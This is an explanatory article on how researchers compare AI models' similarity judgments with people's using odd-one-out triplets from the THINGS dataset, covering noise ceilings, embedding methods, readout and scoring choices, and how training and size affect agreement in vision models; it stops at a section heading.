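# Do larger and multimodal AI models judge similarity more as people do? Evidence from odd-one-out tests

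## What is an odd-one-out judgment, and what do people's judgments look like?

An odd-one-out judgment is a choice among three objects. A person looks at, say, a cat, a dog and a candelabra and picks the one least like the other two. The choice also marks out a pair: whoever picks the candelabra has treated the cat and the dog as more alike than either is to the candelabra. Psychologists have used such choices for decades to study how people represent objects in the mind. More recently, researchers have begun to put the same triplets, as they call the groups of three, to AI models. They compare the models' choices with people's and call the agreement between the two "alignment". (Elsewhere in writing on AI the word usually means that a model does what its developers intend, which is a different matter.)

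These researchers want to know whether models judge similarity more as people do when the models grow larger or learn from images as well as text, and whether such agreement would show that a model shares human concepts. Both questions depend on what human choices are like, and those are less orderly than the cat and dog example suggests. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) sets that easy triplet beside a harder one: a knife, a table and a candelabra. A candelabra stands on a table, a knife and a candelabra are often both metal, and a knife and a table are both used at dinner, so any of the three could reasonably be the odd one out.

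### Why three objects and not a rating scale

Picking the odd one out of three objects doesn't require people to share a rating scale or put a number on similarity. The obvious alternative is to ask people to rate how similar two objects are, say from one to seven, but people use scales differently, so one person's five is another's three. Ratings also only work if people can inspect how similar two things seem to them and put a number on it, a problem Muttenthaler and colleagues also raise.

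Researchers have also asked people to list the properties of objects and then counted the properties that two objects share. But people leave out what is too obvious to mention. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, give the example of someone who writes that a creature lives in Florida but forgets to write that it is an animal. They also compare the triplet task with one in which people see a reference object and pick the most similar of several candidates. They conjecture that the reference may suggest a single feature and that people may simply rank the candidates on it. They expect that one feature will seldom settle a triplet, because it has no reference object and people have to weigh three pairs against one another.

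Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025), in *What does perceived similarity measure?*, ran eight similarity tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, tasks that rely on response times mostly captured how things look, and sorting tasks mostly captured what things mean. Choice tasks such as the odd-one-out captured both. A model can therefore agree with people on a triplet because two of the objects are red or because two are fruit, and the choice alone does not show which.

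Whether people pair two objects also depends on the third. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Researchers therefore show each object in many different triplets and average across them, though how far similarity can be separated from context remains in dispute.

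### THINGS and the human choices

Nearly all the large-scale human data come from one set of objects, THINGS. This database covers 1,854 object concepts that speakers of American English can name and recognise in a photograph, including animals, tools, vehicles, food, body parts and substances such as sand. It contains 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 for each concept (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023, *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*).

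The odd-one-out experiments used only one photograph per concept. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, saw three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicked on the odd one out. They were told to attend to the object but were given no hint of what should count as odd. Each job had 20 triplets and paid ten cents, and the median choice took just under three seconds. The judgments are therefore quick first impressions of particular pictures. If the photograph of an object happens to be very red, its redness will affect the data as though it were a property of the concept.

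The first large release, which the cognitive neuroscientist Martin Hebart and three co-authors published in 2020, contained 1.46 million choices from 5,301 workers. For the 2023 release, Hebart and colleagues brought the raw total to about 5.5 million choices from 14,025 workers. They then excluded people who clicked too fast or too repetitively, or who reported more than three different ages. This removed roughly 15 percent of the choices and left 4.7 million from 12,340 workers.

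The 4.7 million choices amount to about 0.44 percent of the roughly 1.06 billion triplets that can be formed from 1,854 objects. At half a cent per choice, collecting one answer for every triplet would cost about $5.3 million. Hebart and colleagues instead drew triplets at random so that every pair of objects appeared about equally often, in eight triplets on average.

Most triplets were therefore judged only once, and researchers pool the answers as if they all came from one person. In the *VICE* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the participants as Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and note that a chef might well group foods differently from a layperson. Most comparisons between people and AI models rely on this group's judgments.

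### How well could any model do?

Since people disagree, no model can match all of their choices. Suppose that 60 percent of people shown the knife, the table and the candelabra pick the candelabra, 30 percent the table and 10 percent the knife. The best possible predictor always picks the candelabra and matches 60 percent of their choices. The noise ceiling is the average of this best score over many triplets. The floor is one third, the score expected from random guessing.

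On the triplet just described, a model can match people's choices at most 60 percent of the time, by always naming the most popular answer. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, since two people drawn at random make the same choice only 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always names the most popular answer therefore predicts people better than a typical person does. A model that answered at random in the proportions 60, 30 and 10 would reproduce the human spread perfectly but would also score only 46 percent.

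Measuring the ceiling requires many answers to the same triplet. Zheng and colleagues picked 1,000 triplets at random and collected 25 answers to each. After they removed careless participants, 614 triplets still had at least 20 answers. For these triplets, the most popular choice received 67.3 percent of the answers on average. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite 67.22 percent, plus or minus about one point, for the data released in 2020. Most comparisons with AI models use this figure. Hebart and colleagues obtained values between 67.67 and 68.91 percent for three separate sets of repeated triplets in the larger dataset.

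All of these numbers are probably a little too high, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation uses the most popular answer in the sample, and some answers are the most popular by luck. If 25 people chose entirely at random among three answers, the most popular would still get a little over 40 percent of the votes on average, rather than a third. The ceiling also depends on the stimuli. In the *VICE* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues estimate it at only 60.7 percent for triplets of adjectives.

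The ceiling of about 68 percent could be so far below 100 percent because people are inconsistent or because they differ from one another. To test this, Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet twice within a job, at least 16 triplets apart. Participants made the same choice 86.34 percent of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, so the true figure is likely lower. Still, the gap between this figure and the ceiling suggests that much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is stable disagreement between individuals. A model that reaches the usual ceiling predicts the majority choice but doesn't capture these individual differences.

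### From choices to a similarity matrix

More than 99 percent of the triplets have no human answer, so researchers predict the missing answers with a statistical model fitted to the ones they have. The standard model is SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It represents each object by a vector, which is a short list of numbers. Each number is zero or greater and gives the degree to which the object has some property. The fitting procedure finds these properties from people's choices alone.

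In the 2023 version each object starts with 90 random numbers between zero and one. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, and add everything up. A property raises the similarity of two objects only if both have it. The three similarities in a triplet of objects i, j and k then become probabilities through a rule known as the softmax:

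p(i and j form the pair) = exp S(i,j) / [exp S(i,j) + exp S(i,k) + exp S(j,k)]

Here S(i,j) is the similarity of i and j, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the similarities are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and candelabra, and 0.15 for dog and candelabra. The middle column below gives the resulting probabilities. The last column gives the probabilities if we first divide every similarity by 0.1.

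| Pair | Similarity | Probability | Probability after division by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 0.495 | 0.998 |
| cat, candelabra | 0.10 | 0.246 | 0.001 |
| dog, candelabra | 0.15 | 0.259 | 0.001 |

The divisor is called the temperature. It does not change which pair ranks first, or therefore which object is the odd one out, but it strongly affects how confident the prediction is. If similarities could only lie between zero and one, the plain softmax could never give the top pair a probability above about 0.58, however obvious the answer. SPoSE uses no temperature and does not need one, because its vectors can be of any length. Where people are nearly unanimous, the fitting procedure can make the numbers in the vectors larger.

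Fitting means adjusting the vectors, a small batch of triplets at a time, to reduce a penalty that has two parts. The first part is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gave to the pair the person chose. In the example, it is 0.70 if the person paired the cat with the dog and 1.40 if the person paired the cat with the candelabra. The second part, called the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the numbers in all the vectors, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tune on held-out choices. It pushes every number towards zero unless the number helps predict choices.

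The sparsity penalty also reduces the number of dimensions. If two of the 90 dimensions are nearly identical, a single dimension √2 times as large gives nearly the same dot products, but its values add up to only about 71 percent as much. The fitting procedure therefore merges the two, and the spare dimension shrinks towards zero. Hebart and colleagues deleted every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. They repeated the fit from 72 random starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions.

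Many of the dimensions are easy to recognise. In the original version, which had 49 dimensions, some corresponded to categories such as animals or food, others to materials such as metal or wood, and one to the colour red. A typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. The names are interpretations, though. For the version with 66 dimensions, one of the researchers looked at the objects and wrote the labels by hand.

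The last step is to compute a similarity matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of objects. For each of the 1.7 million pairs, researchers use the softmax to compute the probability that a third object is the odd one out, then average this probability over all 1,852 possible third objects. The entry for cat and dog is thus the probability that people would put the two together when the third object is picked at random from the rest of THINGS.

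Because the table rests on so few of the possible triplets, Zheng and colleagues checked it on 48 objects from 48 different categories, for which they collected answers to all 17,296 possible triplets. They refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of the 48. The refitted model predicted 59.2 percent of the individual choices, while the same method reached 63.7 percent on random triplets, against the ceiling of 67.3. The 48-object triplets were harder than usual because no two objects shared a category. The predicted similarities of pairs still correlated at 0.899 with the measured ones, since averaging over many third objects removes most of the noise in single choices.

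Despite these strong results, the human similarity matrix used in many comparisons with AI models is still a reconstruction, and the check covers broad differences between categories better than fine differences within them. The larger dataset helped with the fine differences. When Hebart and colleagues compared predictions with eight existing sets of ratings for objects within a category, such as animals or vehicles, the 66-dimensional version did better than the 49-dimensional one on seven.

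VICE, or Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings, is a Bayesian variant of SPoSE. It uses the same dot products and softmax, but estimates a mean and a margin of uncertainty for each number. It replaces the sparsity penalty with a prior assumption that most numbers are close to zero while the rest spread widely. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have a value above zero on it with high confidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that VICE predicted people's judgments on the 1.46 million choices as well as SPoSE did (63.8 against 63.7 percent), using an average of 44 dimensions instead of 52. With only 5 percent of the data, SPoSE did barely better than guessing, while VICE did much better.

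The number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data, so 66 should not be read as the number of dimensions in the human mind. A newer method, from *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), starts from a similarity matrix instead of choices, so it also works on brain recordings and the internal vectors of AI models. The paper reports dimensions that match those from methods built for a single task.

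### The models on the other side of the comparison

SPoSE and VICE summarize human choices, so they cover only the objects in the triplets and cannot process pictures. The AI models that researchers compare with people can process new material, and they differ mainly in what they learned from. Image classifiers learn to assign photographs to a fixed list of labels, usually those of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. Self-supervised vision models learn from pictures without labels, for instance by producing similar vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph. Image–text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with their captions. Language models learn from text, mostly by predicting the next word, and multimodal language models also accept images and answer in text. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal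 large language models*, gave the triplet task to one language model and one multimodal language model. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the THINGS photographs, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs themselves, and each made about as many choices as the human crowd had. Both systems are now several generations old. With closed models like these, researchers can use only the answers. With open models, they can also compute the odd one out from the model's internal vectors, and the two methods can give different scores.

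## How is a model's agreement with people measured?

To measure agreement, researchers obtain similarity judgments from a model and score them against human ones. The result depends heavily on how they do both, and a change of method can change which of two models agrees more with people. With the simplest method, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a large version of CLIP matched 46.7 percent of human choices, and AlexNet, an early image classifier, matched 50.5 percent. After they fitted a transformation of each model's vectors to human choices, CLIP matched 60.6 percent and AlexNet 53.8 percent.

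### Zero-shot readout

The simplest method takes the odd one out directly from the model's internal vectors. Researchers call it zero-shot because they fit nothing to human data. They feed the model the three photographs one at a time and record the numbers that one of its layers computes for each. Every photograph thus becomes a vector x, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The similarity of objects i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

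S(i,j) = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers compute the cosine for all three pairs of objects in a triplet and find the pair with the highest value. The remaining object is the model's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human choice.

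Dividing by the lengths can change the answer. Suppose a model had only two numbers per object: (3, 1) for the cat, (3, 2) for the dog and (4, 12) for the candelabra.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 11 | 0.96 |
| cat, candelabra | 24 | 0.60 |
| dog, candelabra | 36 | 0.79 |

The candelabra is the odd one out by the cosine, but the cat is by the dot product, because the candelabra's vector is so long that it has a large dot product with both animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried both measures and found that the cosine nearly always did as well or better. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also uses the cosine, to score 162 vision models on about 4.58 million individual human choices. It then sets half of the columns in each model's table of vectors to zero and scores the model again, to show how much of the agreement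 the other half accounts for.

Measured agreement also depends on which layer of the model is used. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that early layers agreed with people less than the last ones. The final layer of an image classifier, which has one number per label, did better than the layer just before it when the classifier was trained with the standard loss, but the second-to-last layer often did better in other classifiers. The researchers reported the higher of these two scores for each ImageNet classifier but used a single fixed layer for CLIP and other image–text models, which gave the classifiers a small advantage.

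Odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which pair a model rates most similar. A model that rates the cat and the dog as slightly more similar than the other pairs scores the same as one that rates them as far more similar. To measure confidence too, Muttenthaler and colleagues turned the similarities into probabilities, using a temperature tuned for each model. They sorted the triplets into ten bands by the probability of the top pair, and chose the temperature that brought these probabilities closest to the model's actual accuracy in each band.

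Using the cosine also assumes that similarity is the same in both directions and that the similarity of two objects doesn't depend on the third. The third object can still change the choice. If milk is closer to wine than to a tomato, and closer to a tomato than to a table, fixed similarities reproduce the switch in the earlier example, but they cannot make milk and a tomato more alike in one triplet than in another. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence that human judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. It also cites Robert Nosofsky's 1986 work, in which geometric similarity fitted human judgments very well once each dimension had a weight specific to the context.

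### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model's similarities with people's across all pairs of objects. Researchers build one similarity matrix for the model and one for people, with the same objects in the same order. The model's similarities can be the cosines between its vectors. Each matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal only compares objects with themselves, so researchers keep only the values above the diagonal. Four objects give six values, and the 1,854 objects in THINGS give 1,717,731. The RSA score is the correlation between the model's values and people's.

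Most researchers use the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. If there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs of objects and d is the difference between a pair's rank for people and its rank for the model. The score is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Because only ranks count, a model whose cosines all lie between 0.6 and 0.9 can still agree perfectly with a human matrix that runs from zero to one.

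For THINGS, the human matrix is usually SPoSE's reconstruction, so an RSA score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with SPoSE rather than with people's raw choices. The 66 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues found predict 64.1 percent of held-out choices, a few points below the noise ceiling. A model that predicted people's choices better than SPoSE does could therefore lose RSA points where it differs from SPoSE.

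Some human matrices don't depend on SPoSE. Muttenthaler and colleagues also used two smaller datasets, of 118 and 144 photographs, in which 20 people each arranged the photographs on a screen, placing similar ones close together. A result that holds across both kinds of task is less likely to be specific to the odd-one-out task.

### One example, two rankings

One model can match people better than another on RSA but worse on odd-one-out accuracy. As an example, the table below ranks the six possible pairs of four items (a cat, a dog, a candelabra and a table) from most to least similar, for people and for two invented models.

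| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| candelabra, table | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog, table | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| cat, table | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| dog, candelabra | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| cat, candelabra | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Spearman correlation with people** | | 0.886 | 0.943 |
| **Odd-one-out choices matched** | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Model A swaps the first and second pairs in people's ranking, and also the fourth and fifth. Four ranks are off by one, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886. But all of the model's odd-one-out choices match people's. Both pair the cat with the dog in the two triplets that contain both animals, and the candelabra with the table in the other two.

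The swaps don't lower model A's measured agreement with people because the swapped pairs have no object in common. Comparing cat–dog with candelabra–table takes four objects, as does comparing cat–table with dog–candelabra, but a triplet has only three. Therefore, no odd-one-out question about these objects could reveal where model A differs from people.

Model B swaps only the second and third pairs, and its correlation is higher, at 0.943. But both pairs include the table, so swapping them changes an answer on the odd-one-out test. Given the dog, the candelabra and the table, model B pairs the dog with the table and chooses the candelabra as the odd one out, while people choose the dog.

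Both measures are legitimate, but they assess different aspects of agreement. An odd-one-out choice depends only on which of three pairs is closest. A Spearman correlation gives the order of pairs that have almost nothing in common, such as cat–candelabra and dog–candelabra, as much weight as the order of similar pairs. THINGS is so varied that it contains many of these unrelated pairs.

Comparisons between models and brains face a similar problem. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, point out that RSA compares overall geometry and ignores which features a model or a brain uses for a given task. For two categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction that best separates them in a model's vectors and the direction that does so in recordings from monkeys' visual areas. They then checked whether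 each image fell at a similar place along both directions. By this measure, models that were better at classifying ImageNet pictures resembled the monkeys less (r = −0.70). An earlier benchmark had found the opposite trend, at least among weaker models.

### Linear probe

A model may hold the information that people use and give it too little weight. Its vectors might encode whether something is edible in a few numbers and the background of the photograph in hundreds, in which case the background would dominate the cosine. A linear probe corrects such imbalances by multiplying every vector by the same matrix W:

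S(i,j) = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j)

For a vector of p numbers, W is a p-by-p matrix, and each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of the old ones. W can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them.

Muttenthaler and colleagues turn the three similarities into probabilities with the same softmax that SPoSE uses. They then adjust W to minimise

L(W) = −(1/n) Σ log p(the pair the person chose) + λ‖W‖²

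The sum runs over the n training triplets. The two terms serve the same purposes as in SPoSE, but here the second term, called regularisation, is λ times the sum of the squared weights in W. The researchers used cross-validation to choose λ separately for each model from five values between 0.0001 and 1.

Regularisation is necessary because W has so many weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, computes 2,048 numbers per photograph just before its final layer, so W has about 4.2 million weights, roughly ten times the number of human choices available to fit it.

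Neither regularisation alone nor testing on new triplets makes the score trustworthy. The new triplets contain the same 1,854 objects, and with 2,048 numbers per vector, a matrix can normally map 1,854 different vectors to any positions. In principle, W could move every object to its place in the SPoSE embedding. It would then match about 64 percent of human choices even if the model's vectors were random, so the score would reflect only the human data.

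Researchers therefore have to hold out objects as well as triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues assign two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and they discard every triplet that mixes the two groups. About 30 percent of triplets, (2/3)³, should fall entirely in the training group and about 4 percent, (1/3)³, entirely in the test group. This rule discards about two thirds of the 1.46 million choices, leaving some 433,000 for fitting and 54,000 for testing. A split of three quarters to one quarter would have left 616,000 for fitting but only 23,000 for testing.

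Even then, the test objects come from the same task and the same crowd. As a further check, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the matrices fitted on THINGS to the two datasets of arranged photographs without refitting, and agreement rose there too. A probe measures how much of human similarity a weighted recombination of the model's numbers can recover, given hundreds of thousands of human answers to learn from. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) uses simulated experiments to examine a separate question, whether the model that scores highest after such fitting is also the one most like people.

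### Prompted readout

Researchers have to put the question to closed chat models in words, and some prefer to do so even with open models. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models this way in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*. They argue that nobody knows which layers of a language model should be compared with people, and that giving people and models the same kind of test is fairer.

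They selected 128 THINGS objects and gave the models only their names. The question was "Which item is most similar to item x: item y or item z?", followed by an instruction to respond with only the item name. For models without instruction tuning, which only continue a text, they added "Answer:" at the end. Each model answered 35,000 of about a million possible questions.

As with the human data, a fitted embedding fills the gaps in the model's answers. The procedure places each object at a point in a 30-dimensional space and moves the points until, as far as possible, the object that the model picked as more similar to a reference object also lies nearer to it. Studdiford and colleagues chose 30 dimensions because that many captured over 95 percent of the variance in the human embedding. Theory suggests that fitting n objects in d dimensions takes about n × d × log₂ n answers, which here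 is 128 × 30 × 7, or roughly 26,900. The researchers collected more to allow for noise and held out a fifth of the answers to check the fit.

The model's points and the human points can't be compared directly, because the axes of the two spaces have nothing to do with each other. Procrustes analysis solves this by shifting, rotating and rescaling the model's whole cloud of points, without bending it, until it lies as close as possible to the human one. Let h_i be the human point for object i, m_i the model's point after this adjustment, and h̄ the centre of the human points. The score is

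R² = 1 − Σ‖h_i − m_i‖² / Σ‖h_i − h̄‖²

The score is 1 if the two clouds of points have exactly the same shape. A score of 0.5 means that the leftover squared distances add up to half the spread of the human points, not that the model matches half of the human choices. Random points would score somewhat above zero because the analysis picks the rotation that fits best.

Studdiford and colleagues also computed an RSA correlation and a related measure, centred kernel alignment, from the same points. Across models, the three scores correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so the choice of score hardly affects which models rank highest. But all three are computed from the same fitted points, so they would share any distortion that the question or the fitting introduced.

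A simpler approach is to ask the model for similarity ratings. In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings form a similarity matrix directly, without an embedding. To imitate a group of participants, they gave the model different titles and surnames, such as Ms. Kim or Dr. Nguyen, and averaged the results. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.70 with human ratings of the same words, and GPT-3.5's at 0.46.

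The simplest approach is to count how often the model's answer matches people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested chat models on 500 THINGS triplets. Each triplet appeared as a single image with the objects numbered 1 to 3, and the prompt asked for the number of the odd one out. For vision models that don't chat, the study used the cosine readout on the three separate photographs.

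A chat model can score low for reasons unrelated to similarity. Several of the small open models in this test gave nearly the same number every time. Because the human choice was listed first in 39 percent of the triplets, a model that always answers "1" scores 0.39, above the one third expected from random guessing. Athreya and Malladi therefore treat any score below 0.39 as guessing. They also exclude answers that they cannot read as a choice, because they consider a refusal or a formatting error to be evidence about following instructions, not perception.

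### The question and the input

The questions "which is the odd one out?" and "which is more like x?" give different information, although Studdiford and colleagues describe them as equivalent. Choosing the odd one out means judging the other two items to be more similar to each other than either is to the odd one. Someone who says that the cat is more like the dog than like the candelabra has compared only two pairs, and has not said how similar the dog is to the candelabra.

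Unlike the odd-one-out task, the question can also force a model to choose between two poor matches, such as whether a candelabra is more like a cat or a dog. Random guessing is right half the time on this question, compared with a third of the time on the odd-one-out task. The *VICE* paper's conjecture that a reference object draws attention to a single feature applies here too. Studdiford and colleagues say that the two tasks yield comparable structures, but their human data come from one task and their model data from the other, so some of the distance between people and models may come from using different tasks.

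The input also differs. The THINGS participants saw photographs, and a model given only the word "candelabra" has no information about the colour of the one in the photograph. Images supply such details, but Ogg and Wolmetz found that GPT-4 given words agreed better with the SPoSE embedding than GPT-4-Vision given images. The two were different versions of the model, so the input may not be the only cause.

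### Why there are ceilings of 67 and 86 percent

Published comparisons divide a model's score by one of two ceilings, about 67 percent or 86.3 percent. The lower one is the usual noise ceiling, which applies when researchers score a model against individual choices by many different people. The higher one is the rate at which people repeated their own choices in a test by Hebart and colleagues. They also showed the 1,000 triplets from that test to different people, so easier triplets do not explain the gap.

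The 86 percent figure is a rough guide to how well a model could predict one person if it had learned that person's habits, so it is the wrong ceiling for a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Athreya and Malladi also use it, but they score models against the majority choice on each triplet and describe 0.863 as the rate at which the majority choice repeats. Hebart and colleagues' figure is for individual choices, and the ceiling for majority choices is different. In the example of the knife, the table and the candelabra, 60 percent of people pick the candelabra. A model that also picks it matches 60 percent of individual choices but 100 percent of majority choices. If enough people have judged each triplet to establish the majority, the ceiling is close to 100 percent. If only one person has judged each triplet, the "majority" is that person's choice and the ceiling is about 67 percent.

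The choice of ceiling greatly affects how good a model looks. An accuracy of 60 percent is 89 percent of the lower ceiling but 70 percent of the higher one. Selecting triplets can also change the ceiling. When Muttenthaler and colleagues study single concepts such as animals or vehicles, they keep only the triplets for which VICE correctly predicts the human choice, so that a perfect model could score 100 percent.

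Scores also need to be compared with chance. When a model predicts individual choices, guessing gives 33 percent and the best possible model would score about 67 percent, so a score of 50 percent is roughly halfway between the two.

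## In vision models, does size or training explain agreement with people?

Training explains much more of the agreement with people than size does, at least among the vision models researchers have compared. Most of the evidence comes from a paper that Muttenthaler and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023, which also supplied the CLIP and AlexNet scores above. They concluded that scaling alone is unlikely to give neural networks the concepts people use. Newer results mostly agree with their findings about size, but the paper's conclusion about scaling is broader than its evidence.

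### Changing one thing at a time

Vision models differ in architecture (how the layers are arranged), size, training data and objective (the quantity that training minimises). They usually differ in several of these at once, so a ranking of models doesn't show which difference matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 models and picked out groups whose members differed in as few ways as possible.

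The models in one group were all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and differed mainly in their training objective. All of them labelled 77 or 78 percent of ImageNet test pictures correctly, but their agreement with people varied much more. In the zero-shot test, where nothing was fitted to human data, a model trained with label smoothing, which teaches it to leave a little probability on the wrong labels, matched 45.8 percent of human choices. A model trained with a cosine softmax, which scores labels by the angles between vectors, matched 52.8 percent. The zero-shot test also compares angles, which may have helped the cosine softmax model, but that model was still among the best after linear probing, which uses dot products. Scores after probing ranged from 49.9 percent for a model trained on squared error to 56.7 percent for the cosine softmax model.

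Another comparison kept the training objective the same across 16 architectures. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.7 to 80.8 percent, yet after probing they all matched between 55.0 and 56.1 percent of human choices. Changing the architecture therefore shifted agreement by about one point, compared with almost seven for changing the objective.

The training objective also mattered when models learned without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are contrastive, which means they learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph and different vectors to copies of different photographs. Barlow Twins and SwAV don't have the second requirement and use other methods to avoid giving every picture the same vector. All four were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

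| Model | Contrastive? | ImageNet accuracy | Nothing fitted | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | yes | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Barlow Twins | no | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| SwAV | no | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |

The two contrastive models were worse at classifying pictures but agreed more with people. Models trained by two older methods, reordering the pieces of a picture or guessing how far it is rotated, matched only about 40 percent of human choices without any fitting.

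### Size within a family

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared size only among ImageNet models and found no relationship between a model's parameter count (its number of adjustable weights) and its odd-one-out accuracy. Their full list of scores also includes CLIP models of several sizes. The table gives accuracy after probing, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Family | Training data | Sizes | Accuracy after probing (%) |
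|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first source | ImageNet | 50, 101, 152 | 56.05, 55.95, 56.04 |
| ResNet, second source | ImageNet | 50, 101, 152 | 53.72, 52.06, 50.74 |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | B0 to B7 | 50.82, 51.30, 49.33, 50.79, 50.65, 51.47, 51.56, 52.41 |
| CLIP ResNet | CLIP's image–text pairs | 50, 101, 50x4, 50x16, 50x64 | 59.92, 60.22, 60.38, 60.86, 61.07 |
| CLIP vision transformer | CLIP's image–text pairs | B/16, L/14 | 60.72, 60.64 |

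The first two rows show the same three architectures. The ResNet-50 from the first source labels 76.9 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly and the one from the second source 80.9 percent, so their makers must have trained them differently. Size makes no difference to agreement with people among the models from the first source, while larger models from the second source agree with people less. Agreement differs by 2.3 points between the two versions of ResNet-50, which is more than any family in the table gains from its smallest to its largest model.

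The CLIP ResNets are an exception, since their scores rise with each increase in size. If size had no effect, five scores would line up in that order by chance only 1 time in 120. The gain is only 1.2 points, but it hints that greater size may help when a model has enough training data. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures, while the usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million pictures.

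Being better at classifying pictures hardly improved agreement with people either. Across all the models, ImageNet accuracy correlated with odd-one-out accuracy at r = 0.099 zero-shot and 0.222 after probing (an appendix to the paper gives 0.213). ImageNet accuracy thus accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy and 5 percent after probing.

The researchers checked whether the odd-one-out format could explain why better ImageNet classifiers don't match people's choices more closely. They made 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, another set of labelled pictures. Two pictures in each triplet came from the same broad category and the third from a different one, so the labels determined the right answer. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that better classifiers are better at finding the odd one out when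 categories define it.

### Training data

Models trained on larger and more varied data agreed with people considerably more, though this is clear only after probing. All the image–text models then matched about 60 percent of human choices or more, while no model trained on the usual version of ImageNet exceeded 56.7 percent. ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, reached 61.2 percent. JFT-3B is a private Google collection of about three billion pictures in some 30,000 classes. The model learned from labels rather than captions, so captions aren't necessary for a score this high.

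Without a fitted probe, the models' ranking followed a less clear pattern. ViT-G/14 still did well, at 53.9 percent, but CLIP's largest vision transformer fell below AlexNet. Among image–text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree with people less. After probing, this correlation became slightly positive. The extra data therefore seems to help mainly once a probe corrects the weighting.

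Vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, can be compared with the same architectures trained on the usual ImageNet. After probing, the small model (ViT-S/32) scored 56.6 percent with the larger dataset and 48.3 percent with the usual one. The medium model (ViT-B/16) scored 56.5 and 50.5 percent, respectively. Oddly, the large model (ViT-L/16) did not improve, scoring 51.3 and 51.4 percent.

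More surprisingly, models trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than the same architectures trained on ImageNet. EcoSet's makers had chosen its 565 categories because they matter to people, hoping that models trained on them would see more as people do. After probing, AlexNet scored 51.3 percent with EcoSet and 53.8 with ImageNet, and ResNet-50 scored 50.6 percent with EcoSet and at least 53.7 with ImageNet.

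This result now looks less secure. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a later paper with Muttenthaler as first author, reports tests of four architectures on three kinds of triplets. It says that the EcoSet models did worse in most cases, but in its table EcoSet and ImageNet models each did better in six of the 12 comparisons. On triplets of three different categories, which are the most like those in THINGS, the EcoSet models did better in three of the four comparisons. The paper suggests that ImageNet has the advantage because it has more classes. That is hard to reconcile with *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026), which found that networks trained to distinguish eight broad classes agreed with people more than networks trained on the usual 1,000.

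### The plateau at 61 percent

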